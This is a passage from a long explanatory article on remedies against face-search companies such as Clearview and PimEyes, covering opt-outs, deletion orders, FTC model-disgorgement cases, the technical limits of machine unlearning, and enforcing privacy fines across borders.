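This is why opting out of a face-search engine differs from opting out of a mailing list. A marketing company keeps an unsubscribed email address so that it won't write to it again. A face-search company has to keep a biometric identifier of someone who asked it to have none. It can't hash the identifier the way websites hash passwords, because hashes match only when the input is identical, and two photographs of one person give slightly different vectors. If the company deleted the vector too, it would add the person back to its database the next time it collected a picture of them.

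A person who wants to be removed must also submit a photograph, because only the face connects all the pictures of one person. Clearview's records include names from some captions and profiles, but a search by name would miss pictures whose pages don't name the person and would return pictures of other people with the same name. Under the ACLU settlement, Illinois residents can upload a photograph to have their faces blocked from search results. People who distrust the company may not want to send it a clear, recent portrait, which may be better than any picture it already has. Britain's regulator counted Clearview's requests for photographs against it in 2022, reasoning that they might discourage people from objecting.

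Opt-outs are prone to the same errors as searches. One person's request might also block photographs of lookalikes, and it might miss a profile view or a childhood picture of the person who asked. Each request also covers only one person, so in a country of 40 million people, 100,000 requests would cover 0.25 per cent of the population. An opt-out can help someone who is hiding from a violent former partner and knows that the engine exists, but it can't replace an order that covers everyone.

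### An order that could end the business

The English Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge to the British regulator in the week of 19 October 2026, according to a barristers' chambers announcement, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026). Burt reported that Clearview argued a deletion order could end its business.

In the illustration, deleting one country's residents removes 1.4% of the images, and ten such orders would remove at most about 14%, which a company could survive. An order requiring certainty that no UK resident remains would be more dangerous to Clearview, because the safe course would be to delete every image it could not confidently place outside the UK. If location data were the only evidence that counted, and only 2% of images had any, that would mean deleting nearly everything.

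On that reading of the order, Clearview can reasonably object that the British regulator, whose task is to protect people in Britain, would be deciding which photographs of Americans the American police may search. A court could avoid this by requiring best efforts, as British Columbia did, or by setting an error rate the company must achieve. The objection supports a carefully worded order, but it doesn't show that Clearview should be free to keep the data.

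The argument is weaker if the business would end only because it depends on data it had no right to collect. Many unlawful businesses would fail if they had to obey the law, and courts don't usually treat that as a defence. Quebec's reasoning also applies here, because Clearview chose to collect faces without recording where people lived.

The argument also suggests that a deletion order would be effective against Clearview if the company obeyed it. A £7.5 million fine takes some of the company's money, whereas Clearview claims this order might end its business. That claim is weak evidence of the order's actual effect, because a company fighting an order has every reason to exaggerate the damage.

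No British court has yet ruled on whether the deletion terms are justified, because the appeal concerns only jurisdiction. In 2025 the ICO reported that the Upper Tribunal had sent the rest of the case back to the lower tribunal, which would decide it on the basis that the ICO had jurisdiction.

### Evidence of compliance

France has tested most directly whether Clearview will comply with deletion orders. In November 2021 the French regulator, the CNIL, sent the company a formal notice, which it did not obey. The CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) then gave Clearview two months to stop processing the data of people in France and delete what it held, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, according to a client bulletin from the law firm Willkie (2022). In 2023 the CNIL imposed a further €5.2 million.

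Accounts of that second sum differ. *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024), an AFP report in Fortune, described it as a penalty for not paying the original fine. DataGuidance, a legal news service, attributed it to Clearview's failure to comply with the order. The amount fits DataGuidance's explanation, since it equals 52 days at the daily rate. The penalty is good evidence that Clearview had not satisfied the regulator by the deadline, though it doesn't prove that the company deleted nothing.

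In Australia, a 2021 order gave Clearview 90 days to delete Australians' images. The company challenged the order before a tribunal but withdrew in August 2023, which left the order in force. A year later, almost three years after the order, privacy commissioner Carly Kind announced that the regulator would not pursue Clearview further. She cited the investigations in other countries and the American class action, and was not satisfied that more action was warranted. The regulator made no finding that Clearview had deleted the images.

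In Canada, Alberta's order called for a report on Clearview's good-faith steps to comply within 50 days, and British Columbia's called for written evidence of compliance by 25 January 2022. Clearview went to court instead. It told Quebec's commission that it had blocked Canadian IP addresses from its search engine, but CTV News' *Provincial watchdogs order Clearview AI to stop using facial recognition tool* quoted the federal privacy commissioner, Daniel Therrien, as saying that the company had refused to delete the images it had already collected.

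noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has filed complaints against Clearview, writes that the company did not challenge the EU decisions and simply ignores them. The group is an opponent of Clearview, but its account is consistent with the French penalty. None of these authorities has publicly confirmed that Clearview erased a country's faces.

Regulators could check part of this themselves by recruiting residents whose pictures Clearview was known to hold and having someone with access to the engine search for them. If searches for 300 randomly chosen people found none of them, regulators could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such people were still searchable. (This follows from the statistical rule of three, which sets the limit at roughly three divided by the number of people tested.) But the searches would also find nothing if Clearview had only blocked the photographs,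 as it did in Illinois, so someone would have to inspect the company's servers and backups to confirm that it had deleted them.

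## Orders to destroy models trained on unlawfully used data

Model disgorgement, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is an order to destroy a model or algorithm derived from data that a company obtained or used unlawfully. A company that deletes scraped photographs may still keep the face-recognition algorithm it trained on them, because the algorithm learns from millions of faces but runs without them once trained.

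Model disgorgement is named after an older remedy, in which a court makes a wrongdoer hand over the profits of a wrong. It requires a company to destroy the model itself, so it can hurt a company whose model never made any money. It also goes further than an order to delete photographs and facial vectors. Machine unlearning is a set of techniques meant to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch, and a company might offer to use them instead of destroying its model. Engineers sometimes use "disgorgement" for both the legal order and these techniques. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Amazon's cloud business, defines it as eliminating improperly used data together with its effects on a model, so successful unlearning would count.

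### The FTC's orders

Most of the known orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm's overview, traces the first order to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

The company paid Americans a few dollars each to take a personality survey and share their Facebook data through an app. Commissioner Noah Phillips writes in *Opinion of the Commission* that half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The company then promised that the app would not download their names or other identifying information, but the app collected their Facebook user IDs anyway. It took data from about 250,000 to 270,000 users and from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, who had not used the app. Aleksandr Kogan, the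 researcher who ran the app, used the survey answers and the participants' "likes" of public Facebook pages to train an algorithm that could score the friends' personalities from their likes alone.

The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the app's data and any work product that came from it even in part, "including any algorithms or equations", and to confirm this in a sworn statement. The company was already bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so nobody argued against the remedy. There was also reason to doubt a written assurance, because Kogan and an affiliate of the company had certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data, and Phillips found that other people or organisations still had it.

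The next order was against Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app called Ever that about 12 million people installed. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that the company made two false statements. It suggested that face recognition ran only if users turned it on, although until April 2019 most users could not turn it off. It also said that deactivating an account would delete the user's photographs, but kept them indefinitely. Between 2017 and 2019 Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photographs with faces from publicly available datasets to develop its own face-recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

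The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever users. The order made no exception for users who had consented, so Everalbum also had to destroy the model trained on its last dataset, which used only photographs of users who had turned face recognition on. This is easier to justify because those users had agreed to let software sort their albums, which is different from agreeing to help build a commercial product.

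Everalbum had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had destroyed the models. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* says the FTC promised to publish the company's compliance report at the group's request. According to Mintz, the company confirmed the destruction in that report, from January 2022. However, it stayed in the face-recognition business. When the FTC announced the settlement, Paravision said its newest model did not use any Ever users' data.

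In a statement quoted by World Privacy Forum, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called this a correction of earlier policy. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, notes that he contrasted Everalbum's case with those of Google and Facebook, which paid $170 million and $5 billion respectively but did not have to give up their models.

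The FTC then applied the remedy to children's data. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed its weight-management app, Kurbo, to children as young as eight, according to the Justice Department. The company collected their information without the parental notice and consent that federal law requires. The 2022 settlement imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required WW to destroy any models developed from that information. JD Supra, a legal news site, noted that nothing indicated whether any such models existed. The order in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*, a 2023 case about an education platform, similarly covers models built on children's data collected without parental consent or school authorisation.

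The FTC accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of misusing face recognition, not of breaking a promise about it. The agency alleged that from 2012 to 2020 the chain scanned customers in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters but never tested the system's accuracy. Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them and called the police. The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the chain to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

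The FTC has since become more reluctant to issue such orders. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai, an AI company, three million users' photographs, which Clarifai used to train face-recognition models. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match in March 2026. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), the settlement permanently bans OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they collect and share data, but imposes no fine. On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", according to Law360.

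The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai deleted its OkCupid photographs and the models trained on them anyway, Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported. By then it had held the photographs for twelve years, so models trained on them at the start would have had little commercial value.

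| Case | Wrong alleged | Models to destroy | Evidence of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | False promise to app users | Any algorithm derived from the app's data | Sworn statement required |
| Everalbum, 2021 | False statements about face recognition and deletion | Any model developed partly from Ever users' biometric information | Sworn statement required; company report of January 2022 |
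| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting children's data without parental consent | Any model developed partly from that data | Sworn statement required within 90 days |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Unfair use of face recognition on customers | Any model derived from the images | Yearly certification by the chief executive |
| OkCupid and Match, 2026 | Deceiving users about data sharing | None | None required, though Clarifai reported deleting its models |

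Almost all the evidence that companies destroyed their models comes from the companies themselves. Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, so executives have a strong reason to tell the truth, but an employee can copy a model file in minutes. The FTC's power to order destruction is also less settled than the number of orders suggests. Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself and the other companies settled, so none of these cases required a court to decide whether the FTC may destroy a model over its owner's objections.

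### Could the remedy reach a scraper?

Every order in the table involved a broken promise, a breach of children's privacy or harm to a company's own customers. But the remedy is also available against companies that have wronged people they don't deal with, as the FTC's cases against location-data brokers show. In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with Gravy Analytics, which obtained phone locations from other suppliers and had no direct relationship with most of the people it tracked. The company had to delete its historic location data and any products developed from it. The tens of millions of Facebook friends in the Cambridge Analytica case had no dealings with that company either.

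None of the orders was based on public data alone, though several of the cases involved some public material. Everalbum trained on public datasets as well as its users' photographs, and some of Rite Aid's images came from news stories. Neither count in the Everalbum complaint concerned the public datasets. If the company had trained a model only on those datasets, the order would not have covered it.

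The FTC would therefore need a new kind of case to have a model trained on scraped photographs destroyed. Clearview made no promise to the people in its photographs when collecting them, so the FTC would find it hard to argue that the company deceived them. The agency could instead argue that the collection was unfair. Under its statute, an unfair practice is one that causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. People cannot easily avoid a scraper they have never heard of, but Clearview would answer that the benefits to policing outweigh the injury, and the FTC would have to show otherwise.

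Canadian and European regulators are in a better legal position because they have found Clearview's collection unlawful. They have ordered the company to delete photographs and vectors, but no authority appears to have ordered it to destroy the algorithm that computes the vectors. To justify such an order, a regulator would first have to establish which photographs Clearview used to train the algorithm.

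Destroying the algorithm would achieve little if Clearview kept its photographs. A company in Clearview's position could use publicly available technology, as Everalbum did when it launched its face-recognition feature in 2017, or it could buy or train a replacement. It would then have to compute every vector again with the new algorithm. If each processor handled a thousand faces a second, a hundred processors would finish 50 billion faces in less than six days. Collecting the photographs again would take much longer, so the database matters more than the algorithm for a face-search engine. A chatbot works without its training data, so deleting that data leaves the capability intact.

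### Why one record is hard to remove

The effect of one piece of training data can't be subtracted from a neural network, the kind of model behind both face recognition and chatbots, the way a number can be removed from an average. If ten numbers average 50 and one of them is 95, the other nine add up to 405 and average 45. Nobody needs to see those nine numbers to work this out.

Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps. In simplified form, with one record per step, each step is

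*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* × *g*(*x*ₜ, *w*ₜ)

Here *w*ₜ is the set of weights before the step, *x*ₜ is the record the network is learning from, and *η* is a small number that controls the size of the step. The function *g* gives the direction in which the error on that record grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The direction depends on the current weights as well as the record. If a photograph enters training at step 1,000, it changes the weights slightly, which changes the direction of every later step. Subtracting step 1,000 at the end of training would leave the photograph's effects on those later steps in place.

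The only sure way to remove the photograph from an ordinary network is to train a new network without it. For a large language model, this is expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 4.2 million hours, or more than $8 million at $2 an hour. If a developer collected deletion requests and retrained once a month, it would spend about $100 million a year on this model.

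Retraining also causes trouble for the developer's customers. As Achille and colleagues point out, a retrained model generally isn't compatible with the old one, even if its accuracy is similar. A bank that uses face-recognition vectors to verify its own customers, for example, would have to recompute every vector. If it had responsibly deleted the original photographs, it would have to ask every customer for a new one.

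### What sharded training offers

A developer can prepare for removals by dividing the training data into parts, called shards, training a smaller model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. With 100 equal shards, removing one record takes about 1% of the computation needed to retrain everything. Achille and colleagues report methods that reduce this to 0.3%, though the resulting systems make more errors than one trained on all the data together.

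The saving disappears quickly as removals accumulate. Suppose a regulator orders the removal of 1,000 records scattered at random across 100 shards. Each record has a 99% chance of missing any given shard, so the chance that all of them miss it is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

Multiplying this by 100 shards gives an expected 0.004 untouched shards, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain everything. Even 100 records would affect about 63 shards on average, and 10 would affect between nine and ten.

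Sharding works much better when the developer can guess which records it will have to remove together. For example, the developer could put all the photographs from one website in a single shard and drop that shard if a court ruled against their use. But a model trained on one website's photographs may learn the peculiarities of that site, and Achille and colleagues warn that combining such models is likely to make the whole system much less accurate. The method also requires the developer to know where its data came from. A developer that cannot tell which scraped faces belong to residents of one country cannot put them in one shard. Sharding also does not help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

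### Unlearning as a legal remedy

Retraining is expensive, so developers would rather adjust the existing model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that this cannot achieve the legal aims often set for it. Their main point is that people use "unlearning" for two different goals: removal, which means producing a model that a particular record did not influence, and suppression, which means trying to stop a model from producing certain content, whatever data it learned from.

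Removing training data and suppressing outputs are separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. In the paper's example, a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrains the model. The model may still draw something that looks like Spiderman, because it has learned about red costumes, webs and superheroes from other pictures. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman in the model's output does not remove what the model learned from such pictures in training. A developer that promises "unlearning" might therefore comply with an order about outputs but violate one about training data, or vice versa.

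The same distinction applies to facial recognition. Suppose a woman persuades a company to remove her photographs from its training data and retrain its algorithm. The new algorithm can still recognise her, because it learned from other people's photographs how to compute a vector for any face. Retraining would only assure her that the company no longer benefits from her pictures. Removing her photographs and vectors from the search database would protect her much better.

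The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but how this right applies to trained models is uncertain. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring a developer to destroy a whole model at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of the right, since the model also learned from the data of thousands of other people or more. They still see a role for unlearning as part of a developer's reasonable best efforts, as long as nobody treats it as proof of full compliance.

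*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on language models from which selected material had supposedly been removed. Methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness left about 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. The researchers then compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer digits, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, and recovered about 83%. The methods had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding undid many of the changes. A regulator that tested only the uncompressed models would have greatly underestimated how much knowledge remained.

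Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They suppressed a skill in a small language model and then trained a new model to imitate its answers. On language and arithmetic tasks, the new model resisted attempts to restore the skill about as well as a model that had never learned it, and the method used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would need. But the new model learned from one trained on the unwanted data. Under an order like Everalbum's, a regulator could say that the company had developed the new model "in part" from that data and must destroy it as well.

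### Origin or content

The FTC's orders depend on how a company made its model. Under European data protection law, what the model still contains also matters. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board addressed unlawfully trained models in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish data protection authority had requested. The opinion does not bind courts, but national authorities should take it into account.

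The board treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the developer shows that the chance of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, even with all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

If the model still contains personal data, unlawful training may make its later use unlawful too, depending on the case. Another company that deploys the model should make appropriate checks that the developer trained it lawfully. But if the developer makes the model anonymous, the original breach should not affect whether later use is lawful. Unlike the FTC's approach, this gives developers a reason to anonymize their models.

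Regulators can still punish the original breach. The board's list of possible measures includes a fine, a temporary limit on processing and erasure of the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, a regulator may order the developer to erase the entire dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. In judging proportionality, the regulator may consider whether the developer could repair the breach by retraining the model.

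A face-matching algorithm might qualify for the more lenient treatment if nobody could recover the training faces from its weights. It would then be harder to argue that the source of its training photographs bars everyone from using it. That would not make a search engine like Clearview lawful in Europe, because each search and each stored vector would still need its own legal ground.

The largest American copyright settlement over AI training also did not require the developer to destroy any model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which copyright law permits without a licence. But he ruled against the company over the millions of pirated copies it had downloaded to build a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or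 roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them.

Alsup had found the library unlawful but the training lawful, so the authors had little basis for demanding that the models be destroyed. If another court held that the training itself infringed copyright, the argument for destroying a model would be much stronger.

### Deterrence and proportionality

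Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue for severe remedies in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*. They argue that an unlawful copy is a completed act, like a theft, and that nothing a developer does afterwards can undo it. In their view, the developer would still be liable for the original copying even if unlearning worked perfectly and produced a model whose answers were statistically identical to those of one retrained without the data.

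They also argue that a developer that deletes the data still keeps the head start it gained by reaching the market without stopping to negotiate licences. If the worst consequence is having to delete the files, developers have little reason to ask permission first. The *Bartz* settlement gives this argument some support. Anthropic's payment was a record, but it came to less than 1% of the $183 billion valuation at which the company raised money in the month a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval.

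The paper's legal premise is less secure. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that training on copyrighted work without authorisation infringes copyright, and they cite Alsup's ruling on pirated books in support. But the same ruling held that the training was fair use. Alsup did agree with them about completed acts, writing that buying a book later would not excuse an earlier theft of it, though it might reduce the damages. That point concerns liability and does not settle whether a court should order the model destroyed.

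Disgorgement may also deter less than its severity suggests. Suppose a company saves $10 million by not asking for consent and has a 20% chance of facing an order. The order deters a purely profit-minded company only if it would cost more than

$10 million / 0.2 = $50 million

An old face-recognition model that the company was about to replace is worth far less than that. Everalbum had already discarded two of its four models before the FTC acted. To deter such companies, regulators would have to act faster or add a fine. An order costs the company more while the model is still earning money, but destroying the model then also does the most harm to other people.

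Destroying a successful model may interrupt services that innocent customers depend on. The words "in whole or in part" set no minimum, so taken literally they could require destroying a model because of a single unlawful photograph among ten million lawful ones. A company can often replace a small face-recognition model within months, but destroying a large language model that hospitals and schools use every day would also deprive the public of the value of all the lawful data used to train it.

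Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest a less destructive option, saving copies of the model during training. If a source turned out to be unlawful, the developer could return to the last copy made before that source was used and retrain from there. This would preserve much of the training if the source came in late. But if developers mix their data at random, as they usually do, the first of 1,000 unlawful records would on average appear after about 0.1% of training, so almost none of the training could be kept.

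A regulator could instead set a deadline for replacing the model and let existing customers use the old one until then. Customers would have time to switch, and the developer would still pay for retraining on lawful data. The developer would also keep some of its head start, so a fine would have to cover what it gained by using the data unlawfully. Everalbum had 90 days, which allowed some time for a replacement. For a model that takes months to train, the same deadline would amount to a shutdown.

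## Enforcing orders against companies abroad

A regulator that orders a foreign company to delete photographs or pay a fine needs two separate powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to apply its rules to someone's conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to make that person comply, and it normally stops at the border. The classic statement is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 ruling in a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. The court held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, but it left states much freer to apply their laws to events abroad. French law can therefore cover what a company does on a server in New York, but French officials can't seize the server without US permission.

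Regulators have mostly won the argument that their laws apply to Clearview, though it has sometimes taken years. They have had very little success making the company obey or pay.

### Britain: a case still about jurisdiction

The ICO fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022, according to Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR*. Clearview had no office in Britain, so the ICO relied on the monitoring ground in Article 3(2) of the GDPR. That article applies the regulation to a company abroad if its processing is "related to" offering goods or services to people in the country, or to monitoring their behaviour there.

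Clearview answered that its service could not analyse behaviour and that it knew of no client using it to monitor anyone. It also relied on Article 2(2)(a), which excludes processing "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law". All its clients were foreign police forces, security agencies or their contractors, and neither Britain nor the EU regulates how foreign states do such work.

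The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, ruled for Clearview in October 2023. It accepted that the company's clients monitored people's behaviour and that Clearview's processing was related to that monitoring. But it held that the processing fell outside the GDPR because the clients were foreign governments, and it cancelled the fine. On this view, a company could collect photos of any number of people in Britain as long as it sold searches only to foreign governments.

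The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. Wiggin's *The Upper Tribunal hands down judgment in The Information Commissioner v Clearview*, a law firm's account, quotes much of the reasoning. Clearview had argued that regulating a state's supplier was "a kind of back door regulation" of the state, because Clearview's processing and its clients' were "effectively merged". The judges found these activities no more merged than those of any parties who send each other electronic data. They read Article 2(2)(a) as dealing only with the division of responsibilities between the EU and its member states, so it had no bearing on foreign governments.

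Foreign governments are protected by comity. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that the judgment uses this term for the principles of international law that govern relations between states. Both sides agreed that Clearview's state clients were beyond the GDPR's reach, but the judges knew of no legal authority that gave the same immunity to a private company selling its services independently. 5 Essex Chambers' *A clearer view of material scope* (2025) explains that immunity covers a state's servants and agents when they exercise sovereign authority, but not commercial activities.

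The tribunal also went further than the lower one on monitoring, and held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. The Upper Tribunal's official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), explains that monitoring includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data with a view to profiling someone later, even if another organisation does the profiling. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* quotes the judges as saying that no human has to watch, and that it was enough that "the data is available to be accessed should access be needed", provided the company gathered it with that possibility in mind. The judges also read "related to" broadly, so the GDPR would still apply to Clearview if only its clients did the monitoring.

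This definition of monitoring is wide. It probably excludes an archive that saves web pages with no plan to profile anyone, but an ordinary search engine is a harder case because people use it to look up names. The definition hardly matters for Google, which has offices in Europe and is subject to the GDPR anyway. It matters more for a small search company abroad that has no European office.

Clearview's appeal reached the Court of Appeal on 19 October 2026 for a three-day hearing. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three grounds: whether Clearview monitors behaviour, whether its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether working for foreign states takes that processing outside the GDPR. This account comes from the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the ICO. The group argues that the appeal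 fails unless Clearview wins on the first ground, because the company does not claim immunity for its own monitoring.

No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. Four and a half years after the fine, no British tribunal had decided whether Clearview broke the law.

### Canada: a crawler that cannot leave a province out

Canadian courts ask whether a "real and substantial connection" links the company to the province that wants to regulate it. In its February 2026 ruling, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia said this depends on how the province, the subject of the law and the company relate to one another. A court must also consider order, meaning respect between jurisdictions, and fairness to the company. The connection must be substantial, but it need not be stronger than the company's connection to other places.

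Clearview did not dispute that it had done business in British Columbia until July 2020, when it stopped marketing there. It argued that a company should not remain subject to the province's law forever after leaving. The court replied that a regulator keeps its power over what the company did before it left. In 2023, the Supreme Court of Canada had let Quebec's securities regulator pursue people over an alleged share manipulation scheme from 2011 to 2013, even though they no longer did business in the province.

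The main dispute was about the photographs Clearview had kept collecting since July 2020. The company relied on a 2004 ruling about music downloads, in which the Supreme Court considered where the content provider, server, intermediaries and end user were. There was no evidence that Clearview's or Facebook's servers were in British Columbia, and Clearview no longer had customers there. The court hearing Clearview's case thought these factors mattered less than they had twenty years earlier, since people can now upload and download from anywhere and some servers are virtual.

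The court then relied on Clearview's own statements that its crawler took no account of location and that it could not exclude British Columbia. The court reasoned that because the business depends on collecting faces worldwide, access to the province "(and every other jurisdiction) is essential to its operation". It drew on *Equustek*, in which a British Columbia company wanted Google to remove a rival's websites from its search results. In 2015 the province's appeal court had held that Google did business in the province partly because its crawler gathered data there.

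"Essential" overstates Clearview's dependence on faces from British Columbia, which has less than a thousandth of the world's population. Clearview would lose little without those faces, but it does depend on not having to sort the world's faces by place. That still supports the court's conclusion, because a company that avoids sorting has chosen to take everyone's pictures. If Clearview built a filter that kept the province's residents out of its database, it would weaken the case for jurisdiction and do most of what the order requires.

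Clearview warned that the ruling would let British Columbia regulate any company whose crawler picked up one photograph of one resident. The court replied that this case involved a database that had grown from three billion images to thirty billion, with no known geographical limit. The court didn't say how many photographs would be enough for the province to regulate a company. In June 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada's docket still listed Clearview's request for permission to appeal as pending.

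### Why the fines go unpaid

noyb puts the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch fines at roughly €100 million, which is about right if the figure includes penalties for non-compliance. Privacy International writes that Clearview has "rejected, ignored or evaded" the fines issued against it.

A European authority can easily collect a fine from a company with property in its territory by freezing a bank account or seizing money that customers owe. Clearview has no European office, and IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI* quotes its 2021 statement that it "has never had any contracts with any EU customer". If that is accurate, there are no unpaid European invoices to seize either.

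The authority would therefore have to collect in the United States, where no treaty obliges courts to help. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments would not oblige them either, because it excludes administrative matters and privacy claims.

American courts also have a long-standing rule against enforcing other countries' penalties, which Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1825. Under *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court's test is whether a law punishes an offence against the public or compensates a person who was harmed. A data protection fine goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter, so it counts as a penalty. New York, where Clearview has its headquarters, is one of many states whose statute on foreign money judgments expressly excludes fines and other penalties. The British fine would face the same obstacle even if the ICO won every remaining stage of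 the case.

European courts, like American ones, have traditionally refused to collect other countries' penalties, so the rule does not specially favour American companies. It spares judges from deciding which foreign governments deserve help in punishing people.

Compensation is different. The GDPR lets people sue for damage caused by a breach, and *Huntington* suggests that an American court could treat such a judgment as an ordinary debt. But claimants would have to prove actual damage, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough. An American court would also check whether the European court had jurisdiction over the company, and Clearview would dispute that it did.

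Deletion orders are no easier to enforce abroad, as *Equustek* illustrates. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove the rival's websites from its search results worldwide, reasoning that an order limited to Canada would not work. Later that year, a federal court in California granted Google's request to block enforcement of the order in the United States. The judge held that it conflicted with the federal statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Equustek did not defend the case. An order to delete photographs would not necessarily conflict with that statute, but Clearview would certainly raise the First Amendment.

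Austria's data protection authority ordered Clearview AI to appoint an EU representative, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. The GDPR requires this of many companies it covers that have no European office. A representative would give regulators a contact in Europe but few assets to seize, because the European Data Protection Board considers representatives not liable for breaches by the companies they represent.

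### Pursuing the people in charge

A company can stay out of Europe more easily than its managers can if they travel. When the Dutch authority announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. He said directors are liable if they know the company is breaking the GDPR, have the authority to stop it, and fail to do so. After several published decisions against Clearview, its directors could hardly claim they didn't know about the alleged breaches. Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable.

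Collecting a fine from a director in New York would be as hard as collecting one from the company, so a fine would matter mainly to a director who owns property in Europe or plans to go there. Thirteen months after Wolfsen's announcement, noyb wrote that European authorities still had no way to enforce their fines and bans against Clearview.

noyb filed its own criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors on 28 October 2025, against both Clearview and its managers. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that executives could face jail. The headline of PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* goes too far, because a complaint only asks prosecutors to act. No charges had become public by early December 2026.

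The complaint relies on section 63 of Austria's data protection act, which makes it a crime to use unlawfully obtained personal data while intending to profit unlawfully or harm the person concerned. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, argued that since prosecutors run cross-border cases over stolen bicycles, they should run one over the data of billions of people.

The maximum sentence is one year in prison, which is just long enough for a European arrest warrant, so an executive might be arrested when changing planes in Frankfurt. But the United States could not be asked to extradite the executive under its agreement with the EU, which covers only offences that both sides punish with more than a year in prison.

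Clearview's managers could also argue in their defence that the photographs were public. Section 63 applies only if the person concerned has a protected interest in keeping the data secret, and Austrian law recognises no such interest in data that is already generally available. Prosecutors could answer that the facial vectors were never available to anyone, but they would have to persuade a criminal court to accept this distinction, which has so far been tested mainly before regulators.

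### PimEyes and the moving address

The GDPR applies more clearly to PimEyes than to Clearview. PimEyes offers searches to everyone, including people in Europe, so regulators do not need to argue that it monitors people there. It has still been at least as hard to pursue, because its owners and addresses keep changing.

Two Polish software engineers, Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, launched the site in 2017. In 2020 a shell company, Face Recognition Solutions, bought the brand, and the headquarters moved to the Seychelles. Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian law academic who lives in Tbilisi and had met the founders at a Polish university, said he bought the site from an anonymous owner in December 2021 through a company he had registered in Dubai that month. Another company, in Belize, answers questions about the site's rules.

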